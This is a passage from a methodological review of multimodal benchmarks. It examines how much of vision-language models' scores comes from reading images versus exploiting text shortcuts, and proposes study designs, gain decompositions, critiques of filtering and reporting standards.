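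Weak models have answering habits too. When Lan and colleagues withheld the pictures from questions about whether an object was present, six of their seven models almost never answered "yes". A model with that habit scores about 50% on a test where half the right answers are "no". If 80% of the right answers were "no", it would score about 80% and appear to have a powerful shortcut.

The pooled correlation can also be negative when every new version uses more shortcuts than the one before it. In the invented example, if X had shortcut rates of 39, 42 and 45 and Y had rates of 24, 27 and 30, the pooled correlation would be −0.76.

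#### Counting only correct answers

Some studies measure shortcut use only among correct answers. This selection creates a negative correlation between being able to solve an item from the image and being able to solve it by a shortcut, even if the two are unrelated across the full set. Suppose a model can solve half the items from the image and half by a shortcut, and the two are independent. It then gets 75% right. Among its correct answers, the shortcut works on half of the items it can also solve from the image, but on all of the items it can't, since otherwise the answer would have been wrong.

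Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out the size of such distortions for text-only reasoning. Their measure is whether a model's answer changes appropriately when someone edits a step of its reasoning. Let $F$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if the model's original answer was correct and 0 if not. Restricting the measurement to correct answers changes the average of $F$ by

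$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(F, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

In a test of GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the restriction raised the average by 7.4 points. Shortcuts probably weren't the cause, because Pan and Pan's detector found none in these runs. About 43% of the gap came from differences in the number of operations, which made some problems harder than others. Pan and Pan also derive conditions under which the restriction would reverse the ranking of two models, but didn't test that prediction.

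The measured drop in hacks can depend on whether they are counted among all solutions or only correct ones. In the science-problem audit, the share of hacks fell by more than half from DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro among all solutions, but by only about a sixth among correct ones.

#### Noise in the training labels

Mistakes in the training labels can also change the sign of the correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the right answer, then tested them on digits where colour was less reliable. When the training labels were correct, models that did better on the familiar digits also did better on the new ones. When some labels were wrong, the models that did better on the familiar digits did worse on the new ones, unless training stopped before the models had memorised the mistakes.

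### Designs that could separate the hypotheses

Better designs compare models that differ in fewer ways, and measure use directly instead of inferring it from blind accuracy.

#### Successive versions of one lineage

Comparing successive versions of one developer's model removes the differences between model families. The audit of science problems did this, and the share of hacks mostly fell from version to version. But developers change the data, model size and training method at the same time, so we can't tell from a trend across versions what caused it.

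Changing one component at a time is more informative. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested five language models, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, in an otherwise unchanged system for judging sentiment in video clips. When the words pointed to a different answer from the rest of the clip, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.8% and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. All five systems gave the answer the words suggested in 53% to 65% of these cases, although they could solve 63% to 73% of them when the words were removed. This is good evidence that they used the text even when the rest of the clip was a better guide. The results fit neither hypothesis about the direction, but the range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a trend in larger models.

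Results within a model family also depend on the test. *CounterCount* (2026) asked 16 models to count features in ordinary images and in altered ones where the usual number was wrong. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered images gave the usual number. Larger models made this mistake less often in every open family except Gemma 3. Yet in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which also tests counting when the correct number is unexpected, the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL relied on prior knowledge about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. A trend within a family is therefore weak evidence unless it holds on more than one benchmark.

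#### Checkpoints of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing them shows when a shortcut appears, while holding the design and the data source constant. Small examples are the runs on geometry diagrams and shuffled video frames, where grounding or sensitivity to order fell partway through training.

Comparing stages of training can also rule out a suspected cause. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested models that process both audio and visual input on questions they should answer from the sound. One of them, HumanOmniV2, relied on the picture about as much as its base model did. Its later training therefore neither created nor removed the shortcut. A comparison of finished models from different companies could not have shown this.

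#### Item-level models and counterfactual pairs

Averages discard information about which questions a model gets right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, keeps it by estimating an ability $\theta$ for each test-taker and a difficulty $b$ for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, split the ability into four parts:

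$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + v\,\theta_{\text{image}} + t\,\theta_{\text{text}} + vt\,\theta_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the model receives the image and 0 if not, and $t$ does the same for the text. The last part applies only when the model has both. Among 24 models, the most accurate on MMMU had a high estimate for combining image and text. The second and third had high estimates for text alone and limited ability to combine the two. Models can therefore reach high accuracy on the same benchmark in different ways, and no correlation over total scores would show the difference.

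These estimates describe what each model can do with each input, which is closer to availability than to use. Uebayashi and colleagues also found only a weak match between the questions that seemed to require both inputs from models and those that did so for people. The correlation was at most 0.35 on any of the three benchmarks and slightly negative on one. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if most of the models in the pool read charts badly, their failures will distort the estimate of what a chart question requires. Its method therefore starts from an estimate of where the evidence lies in each question and uses the models' responses to correct it.

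Counterfactual pairs would add the missing information about shortcut use. They also prevent differences in blind accuracy, meaning accuracy without the image, from confounding the results. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs images so that the same question has opposite answers, which fixes blind accuracy at 50% however much a model knows, as long as its answers are valid and consistent. With the images and no hints, accuracy was about 30 to 36 points above that level for two Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini. For LLaVA it was only 3.7 points above, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

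A pair of images can reveal a shortcut only if the model can detect the difference between them. An item-level analysis could therefore include checks of basic perception, like the neutral diagrams in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, and estimate how strongly each model follows a cue when it can read the image.

#### Shortcut use on separate items

Measuring accuracy and shortcut use on different items prevents the same lucky answers from raising both scores. Splitting a benchmark at random isn't enough, because if buses are usually red in both halves, a model can still raise its accuracy by assuming that a bus is red. Accuracy should be measured on items where the known cues don't help, and shortcut use on items that test whether the model follows those cues.

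Where separate items aren't available, researchers can hold constant whether a model answers an item correctly without the image. HumanVQA does this for a different question, whether a model's errors resemble those of people who saw the images under certain viewing conditions. It repeats the comparison on only the items each model missed without the image (317 to 498, depending on the model). It also shuffles each model's right and wrong answers 1,000 times among items with similar difficulty and the same result without the image. If the model's errors resemble people's more than the shuffled answers do, the resemblance can't be due merely to accuracy or the language prior.

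#### Training with the shortcuts removed

Researchers could vary the supposed cause directly by training models of several sizes on two sets of questions that are similar in number, subject and difficulty, only one of which allows shortcuts. For each size, they would measure how much more the model trained with shortcuts follows false cues than the other model does. Whether that difference shrinks or grows with size would help distinguish between the hypotheses. The experiment that filtered Video-R1's questions was similar, but it used only one model size, and the two training procedures differed.

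#### What each hypothesis predicts

A false cue in the table is one that points to the wrong answer, like general knowledge about London when the bus is white.

| Design | Ideal evolution predicts | Evidence against it | Opportunistic evolution predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive versions of one lineage | Newer versions follow false cues less often | The rate stays level or rises as accuracy rises | Newer versions follow false cues more often | The rate stays level or falls as accuracy rises |
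| Checkpoints of one training run | Accuracy and success on both items of a pair rise together | Accuracy rises while success on pairs falls | Accuracy rises while success on pairs falls | Both keep rising until training ends |
| Item-level model with counterfactual pairs | Stronger models lead mainly by combining image and text | They lead mainly on text, and follow false cues more | Stronger models lead mainly on text, and follow false cues more | They lead mainly by combining image and text |
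| Shortcut use on separate items | Within a family, models that do better on items without cues follow false cues less elsewhere | There is no relationship, or a positive one | Within a family, models that do better on items without cues follow false cues more elsewhere | There is no relationship, or a negative one |
| Training with and without shortcuts | Shortcuts in training affect larger models less | The effect stays the same or grows with size | Shortcuts in training affect larger models more | The effect stays the same or shrinks with size |

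A flat trend counts against both hypotheses, and mixed results across lineages would suggest that neither holds in general. One lineage is too few to draw a conclusion from. Even if lineages from five companies all moved in the same direction, the result would only be suggestive, because that would happen one time in sixteen if each lineage were equally likely to move either way.

### A plausible test that failed

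A simpler approach than any of these is to test models on data from a new source, assuming that shortcuts learned from the old data will stop working. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for text-only models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage.

The researchers took ten models trained on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about passages. Earlier research had identified shortcuts these models use, such as choosing words close to those in the question, or answers of a typical length. For each of five shortcuts, the researchers split the SQuAD test questions by whether the shortcut worked, and measured how much less accurate each model was when it didn't. They then ranked the models by average reliance on the shortcuts and compared this ranking with the models' rankings by ordinary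 accuracy on six datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (same source as the training data) | 0.70 |
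| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Accuracy on two of the five new datasets was a far worse indicator of shortcut reliance than accuracy on the ordinary SQuAD test. The other three were not clearly better than SQuAD, because with only ten models, the difference between correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 amounts to two or three pairs of models swapping ranks. T5-Large ranked first on NaturalQuestions. It relied less than any other model on closeness to the words in the question, but it lost 15% of its accuracy when answers were not of the expected length, the second-largest loss among the ten models.

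A likely reason is that the new datasets allow the same shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained another model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset separately. When a shortcut failed, the version trained on TriviaQA lost an average of 15.3% of its accuracy, compared with 3.2% for the SQuAD version. Yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models by how much they rely on shortcuts, so a dataset from which models learn shortcuts can still help detect them. The two worst datasets for this ranking have more specialised formats. SearchQA has markers between sections of a passage, and NaturalQuestions has references within the text. The researchers suspect that tests on these datasets mainly measure how well a model handles the format.

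Across the ten models, SQuAD accuracy and average reliance on shortcuts have a correlation of about −0.94, calculated from the paper's scores. This is weaker support for ideal evolution than it looks, because both measures come from the same SQuAD questions, and a model that gets 89% of them right has less room for a large drop than one that gets 81% right.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally, from a mathematical analysis, that new data reveals reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes harmful there. Most of the leading test sets they audited seem not to meet this condition. New photographs of London streets wouldn't meet it either, since most of the buses would still be red. Even tests designed around misleading cues can disagree about which methods best reduce reliance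 on them. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one such benchmark often did poorly on another.

A test can also make models look more dependent on shortcuts than they are. Singla and colleagues wrote new questions directly from the images in existing benchmarks, and open models got only 10% to 16% of them right, far less than on the original questions. The researchers note that the new questions might be harder, which would lower accuracy even if the models had not been guessing the original answers from the text. The models' very low accuracy on the original questions without the images supports this explanation, because guessing from the text can then account for only a small part of the drop.

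## What it would mean for measuring progress

If better-designed studies find that more accurate models rely more on shortcuts, scores could still reflect real progress, because a model can improve at both reading images and exploiting shortcuts. But a reported gain would overstate the improvement in vision, some rankings would be misleading, and a model might do worse in use than its score suggests. Developers can estimate the size of these effects by comparing a model's accuracy with and without the images.

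### Splitting a gain

In the two-route model, a system solves a share $g$ of the items from the image, and a shortcut works on a share $s$ of the rest. The gain in accuracy from an older system to a newer one then has two parts:

$$A_2 - A_1 = (g_2 - g_1)(1 - s_1) + (1 - g_2)(s_2 - s_1).$$

The first part is the gain that better use of the image would bring if the shortcut stayed the same. The second is the gain from the improved shortcut on items the newer system still can't solve from the image. In the invented example, $g$ rose from 0.30 to 0.60, $s$ rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and accuracy rose by 24 points. By this formula, 18 of those points came from the image and 6 from the shortcut.

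If one counts the improvement in the shortcut first, the image accounts for 13.5 points instead of 18, and the shortcut for 10.5. The 4.5-point difference comes from items that the newer system learned to solve both from the image and by the shortcut, so there is no reason to credit them to one improvement over the other. It is better to report a range, here 13.5 to 18 points from the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on quizzes from two medical journals, JAMA and NEJM. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. On the JAMA quizzes, full accuracy rose from 69.9% for GPT-4o to 86.6% for GPT-5, while blind accuracy rose from 68.9% to 82.9%. By the formula, only about 3 to 6 of the 17 points gained in full accuracy came from the images.

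Some of the rest is legitimate, because a doctor would also use the case description. But the 17 points don't measure progress in interpreting medical images.

The same calculation fails on NEJM, where it gives the image a negative contribution even though full accuracy rose by 14 points. This is probably because GPT-4o often refuses to answer when the image is missing. On 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged to need the image, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without it, far below the 20% expected by chance. These refusals make GPT-4o seem more dependent on the image than it was, so the formula is only useful if both models answer nearly every question.

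### When a ranking reverses

A model with $g = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$ scores 80%, while a model with $g = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$ scores 76%, although the second model solves more items from the image. If both models' shortcuts worked half as often, the scores would be 65% and 68%. The second model leads once the shortcuts work less than about 71% as often as they do on the benchmark.

The table applies the two-route formula to four of the models that Gu and colleagues tested. Accuracies are in percent.

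| Model | JAMA, full | JAMA, blind | JAMA, estimated $g$ | NEJM, full | NEJM, blind | NEJM, estimated $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 0.22 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 0.40 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.12 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 0.09 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 0.28 |

On JAMA, GPT-5 is more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but appears to solve far fewer questions from the image. It may not be worse at reading images, because it answers 83% of the questions without them, and the rest may be unusually hard. On NEJM, the two models have nearly the same estimated $g$, and Gemini leads by only two questions on the 175 that need the image. The JAMA ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model reads images better, but these results don't establish that Gemini does.

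Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in how much they gain from the images. In *HumanVQA*, GPT-4.1 scored 87.0% with the images and 59.6% without them, while the newer GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% and 54.3%. GPT-6-Luna gained 6.7 points more from the images, although its score with them was just 1.4 points higher.

Across a wide range of models, though, removing guessable questions seems to change scores much more than rankings. Yuan and colleagues built MMGist by filtering 18 existing benchmarks. They first discarded 9,465 of the 23,250 items because five models could answer them too often without the image. They then removed items that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, and finally those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. The remaining 7,262 items include only 15.7% of the MMMU items in the original pool.

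The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points after filtering, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.98. Twenty-one models moved by at most one place. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the filtered items were also in the original pool and the models range from very weak to very strong.

The gap between the top five and bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points after filtering, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, lost only 12.1 points. If the best models had owed their lead mainly to shortcuts, removing guessable items should have narrowed the gap, so this is some evidence against opportunistic evolution. But removing items that every model answers correctly also widens gaps, and the published totals don't separate the effects of the three filters.

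### From the benchmark to use

When people use a model outside the benchmark, $g$ may stay the same while $s$ changes. Knowing that London buses are usually red still helps the model on a London street, but a cue in the answer options doesn't help when a doctor asks an open question.

Gu and colleagues tested how much success without the images depended on the answer options by replacing wrong options with ones from other questions. On the 175 questions that need the image, replacing all four wrong options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without the images from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly chance. The original set of options must have helped the model find the answer, perhaps because it had encountered the set in training. With the images, the same change raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, since the new options were easier to rule out.

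Another test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". A cautious model without the image should choose it, which would lower its accuracy. But accuracy without the image rose for four of the five models tested and fell only for o3. In practice, models like these would probably give a diagnosis when they should ask for the scan.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers attribute the drops to learned associations between images and answers, although they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. Counting how often the models kept their original answers would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that picks a third option has probably misread the new image rather than followed the old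 association.

Models have made real progress despite these problems. When given the images, GPT-4o answered 46.3% of the 175 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 66.3%. This comparison is more useful than the JAMA scores for someone choosing a model to read scans, because clinicians had checked that these questions need the image.

### What repairs have done to scores

*MMMU-Pro* (2024) was an early attempt to repair MMMU, a popular benchmark for current models. Its developers found that some MMMU questions had little to do with their images, and that models could answer others by combining background knowledge with cues in the options. They first removed questions that language models could answer from the text. The repair didn't last. *MIRAGE* later reported that GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without the images. A filter based on 2024 models can't remove questions that only later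 models can guess.

#### Training a predictor on the test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose looking for shortcuts that models could learn, as well as those they already use. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts and train a small language model on the text and correct answers of four. They then test it on the fifth, and repeat the process until each part has been used for testing once. The model never receives an image. If training raises its score, the benchmark's text contains patterns that help predict the answers.

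The table shows the scores of the language model, Qwen2-7B, before and after this training. The questions in CV-Bench and VSI-Bench are generated from templates, while MMStar's developers had already screened its questions to make sure they couldn't be answered without the image.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
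| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Some of the regularities are easy to find. More than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

The predictor learned almost nothing on MMMU, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Most of that success presumably came from knowledge GPT-4o already had.

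Brown and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, blind scores rose with size, and a larger language model improved accuracy more than the images did. On VSI-Bench, blind scores stayed flat and the gains came from the video. As far as blind accuracy can show, the same models therefore fit opportunistic evolution on MMMU, which tests knowledge, and ideal evolution on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial judgement.

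Models can still learn shortcuts for VSI-Bench if developers train them on similar questions. After training on 10,000 questions from the same templates, LLaVA-Video-7B's score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them. By the two-route formula, only about 4 to 6 points of the gain came from the video. The estimate is rough because VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers.

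Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions, using hand-written rules about which answers were predictable. The trained model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, so the gain from video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4. The repair worked only partly, because training still added 17.4 points on the remaining questions, and only about 7 to 9 of those points came from the video.

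#### Rewriting medical questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the cues out of some questions instead of discarding the questions. In 306 cases the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, so they changed the options to remove the difference. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often, which suggests that the models had been using length as a cue and weren't merely confused by the new wording. Reviewers checked a sample of 150 edits to the options and judged 142 of them medically valid.

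The researchers also selected 1,000 questions, some of them repaired, that should be harder to answer with shortcuts. The table compares average accuracy, in percent, on this subset and on the six datasets they audited.

| Input | Six audited datasets | 1,000-question subset |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.63 | 26.59 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 5.21 |
| Image and options | 43.84 | 28.47 |
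| Options only | 29.71 | 12.33 |

The visual gain rose from 8.7 to 21.4 points. But 5.21% is well below the 20% that random guessing gets on MedThinkVQA, one of the three datasets that supplied the questions. The selection probably favoured questions whose text points models towards a wrong answer. Models even did slightly better when they received the image and options without the rest of the question. The subset therefore tests whether a model can resist misleading text as well as read an image, and its low scores probably understate how well models read ordinary medical images.

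#### Writing new questions and changing the format

Singla and colleagues kept the images and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each one, three based on the original question to varying degrees and one based on the image alone. Without the images, six open models averaged between about 1% and 9% on the new questions. Careful wording can't be the main reason for these very low scores, because the same models did about as badly on the original questions without the images.

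The questions written from the image alone also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of 11 models on the original questions, at 74.3%, but scored 35.9% on the new ones. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% to 42.0%, the highest score on the new questions. Reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for these questions, so the new ranking needs confirmation on questions that people wrote.

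Another repair is to remove the answer options, which can raise scores a lot when they are badly designed. In one task, models count the blocks that make up a 3D object. Adding five options, with the correct answer deliberately placed in the middle every time, raised the accuracy of 12 open models by 39 points on average. Without any images, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 100% by always choosing the third option. The 39-point gain is therefore not an estimate of how much options add on an ordinary test.

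The formatting of answer options can distort a ranking even when their order is well shuffled. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models with 48 ways of formatting the same options, such as "A." or "(a)". On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-lowest to first. Formatting matters partly because of how some models divide text into pieces. If "(A" becomes a single piece, the model never receives the letter A on its own and may fail to give it as an answer.

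Rosenthal and colleagues also compared these rankings with rankings based on open-ended answers to the same questions. Agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.67 and 0.52 on two datasets but only 0.09 on a third, where the two methods ordered just over half of the model pairs the same way.

### Objections to filtering

Filtering is the easiest repair, but it has well-known drawbacks. One is that it may be unfair to the models used to do the filtering. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why with a simple case. Suppose four models try each question, and the developers keep it if fewer than two get it right. If exactly one of three models gets a question right, the question stays only if the fourth gets it wrong. The fourth model therefore fails every question that is kept because of its answer.

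In Li's tests on a coding benchmark, this penalty persisted when the models received the tasks in a different format. Related models that hadn't voted were also at a small disadvantage when half the panel came from their family. Model rankings also changed on the questions kept in a filtered version of MMLU, a knowledge test. The changes that chance and difficulty couldn't explain were mainly among models scoring near chance and descendants of Llama 2, whose family had held half the votes. Li found no clear reversals among the voting models and unrelated models.

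In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found larger effects when a single model did the filtering. They used each of 18 language models to filter four text datasets. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all models, but rankings changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly. Some of this instability was noise. On two datasets, the strongest filters left all models scoring between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions could change a model's rank.

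Both studies used text-only tests, but MMGist allows a rough check for tests with images. Of the five models that screened its questions without the images, two fell in the ranking (Claude Haiku 4.5 by four places and GPT-5-Mini by two), two rose and one kept its place. GPT-5, a relative of GPT-5-Mini, fell from fifth to eighth, but three models had been within half a point of it. Screening with models from five companies evidently didn't penalise all of them, although it may have penalised some.

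Filtering also removes good questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that for 46.1% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Leaving out one model reduced the figure to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on which one. Many of these answers may have been luck. If five models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time, even if the question contains no cue. A filter such as B-Clean, which discards every question that any model answers correctly without the image, will therefore remove many good ones. MMGist reduces this problem by averaging over repeated answers from five models.

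The questions left after filtering may include a disproportionate number of flawed ones, because models also fail when the answer key is wrong. Phang and colleagues found that filtering tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Yuan and colleagues examined 695 items that none of 12 models answered correctly and found that 27.8% were defective. While developing MedQA-MM, Wang and colleagues classified a sample of 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data.

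Repairing a test can also create new shortcuts. If blind models score 5% on questions with five options, a model could rule out its first guess and choose among the other four, raising its blind accuracy to about 24%. That is only slightly above the 20% expected by chance, but on yes/no questions the same method would raise accuracy from 5% to 95%. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers and recommend rerunning their predictor afterwards. They also found that two versions of their predictor chose largely different questions to remove, with only 68 in common out of 1,132.

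These objections are reasons to keep the original questions and publish the filtered score beside the original one. They are also reasons to edit a question rather than delete it when experts can check the edit, especially in medicine, where good questions are scarce. They don't justify relying on unfiltered scores alone, because exploiting the cues raises those scores.

### What a score report should contain

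A report on a multimodal benchmark should let readers work out how much of a score, or of a gain, depends on the image. It should include the following:

- The exact model, date, prompt and answer format, with results for more than one format if the differences between models are small.
- Full accuracy, blind accuracy and the visual gain on the same questions, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
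- The chance rate, and a retention ratio that corrects for it. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance rate from both blind and full accuracy before dividing. For a small Qwen model, the ordinary ratio was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model depended on the images much more on BLINK.
- Scores with the options alone, and with the image and options but no question. Wang and colleagues recommend both for medical tests.
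- Repeated blind runs, which help to identify lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times without the images or video. It passed 67 of them at least once but only 4 every time.
- Results on counterfactual pairs, since none of the measures above shows whether a model follows a shortcut when it has the image.
- Separate results for each type of question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the visual gain ranged from 1.2 points on a set of medical exam questions to 77.3 on questions about documents.
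- The models and rules used in any filtering, along with scores on the unfiltered questions.
- For a claimed improvement, the older model's results under the same conditions and the range of points attributable to the image.

For the two invented systems, the last item would read, "Accuracy rose by 24 points, of which an estimated 13.5 to 18 came from better use of the image." The report should also state the assumptions behind the estimate.
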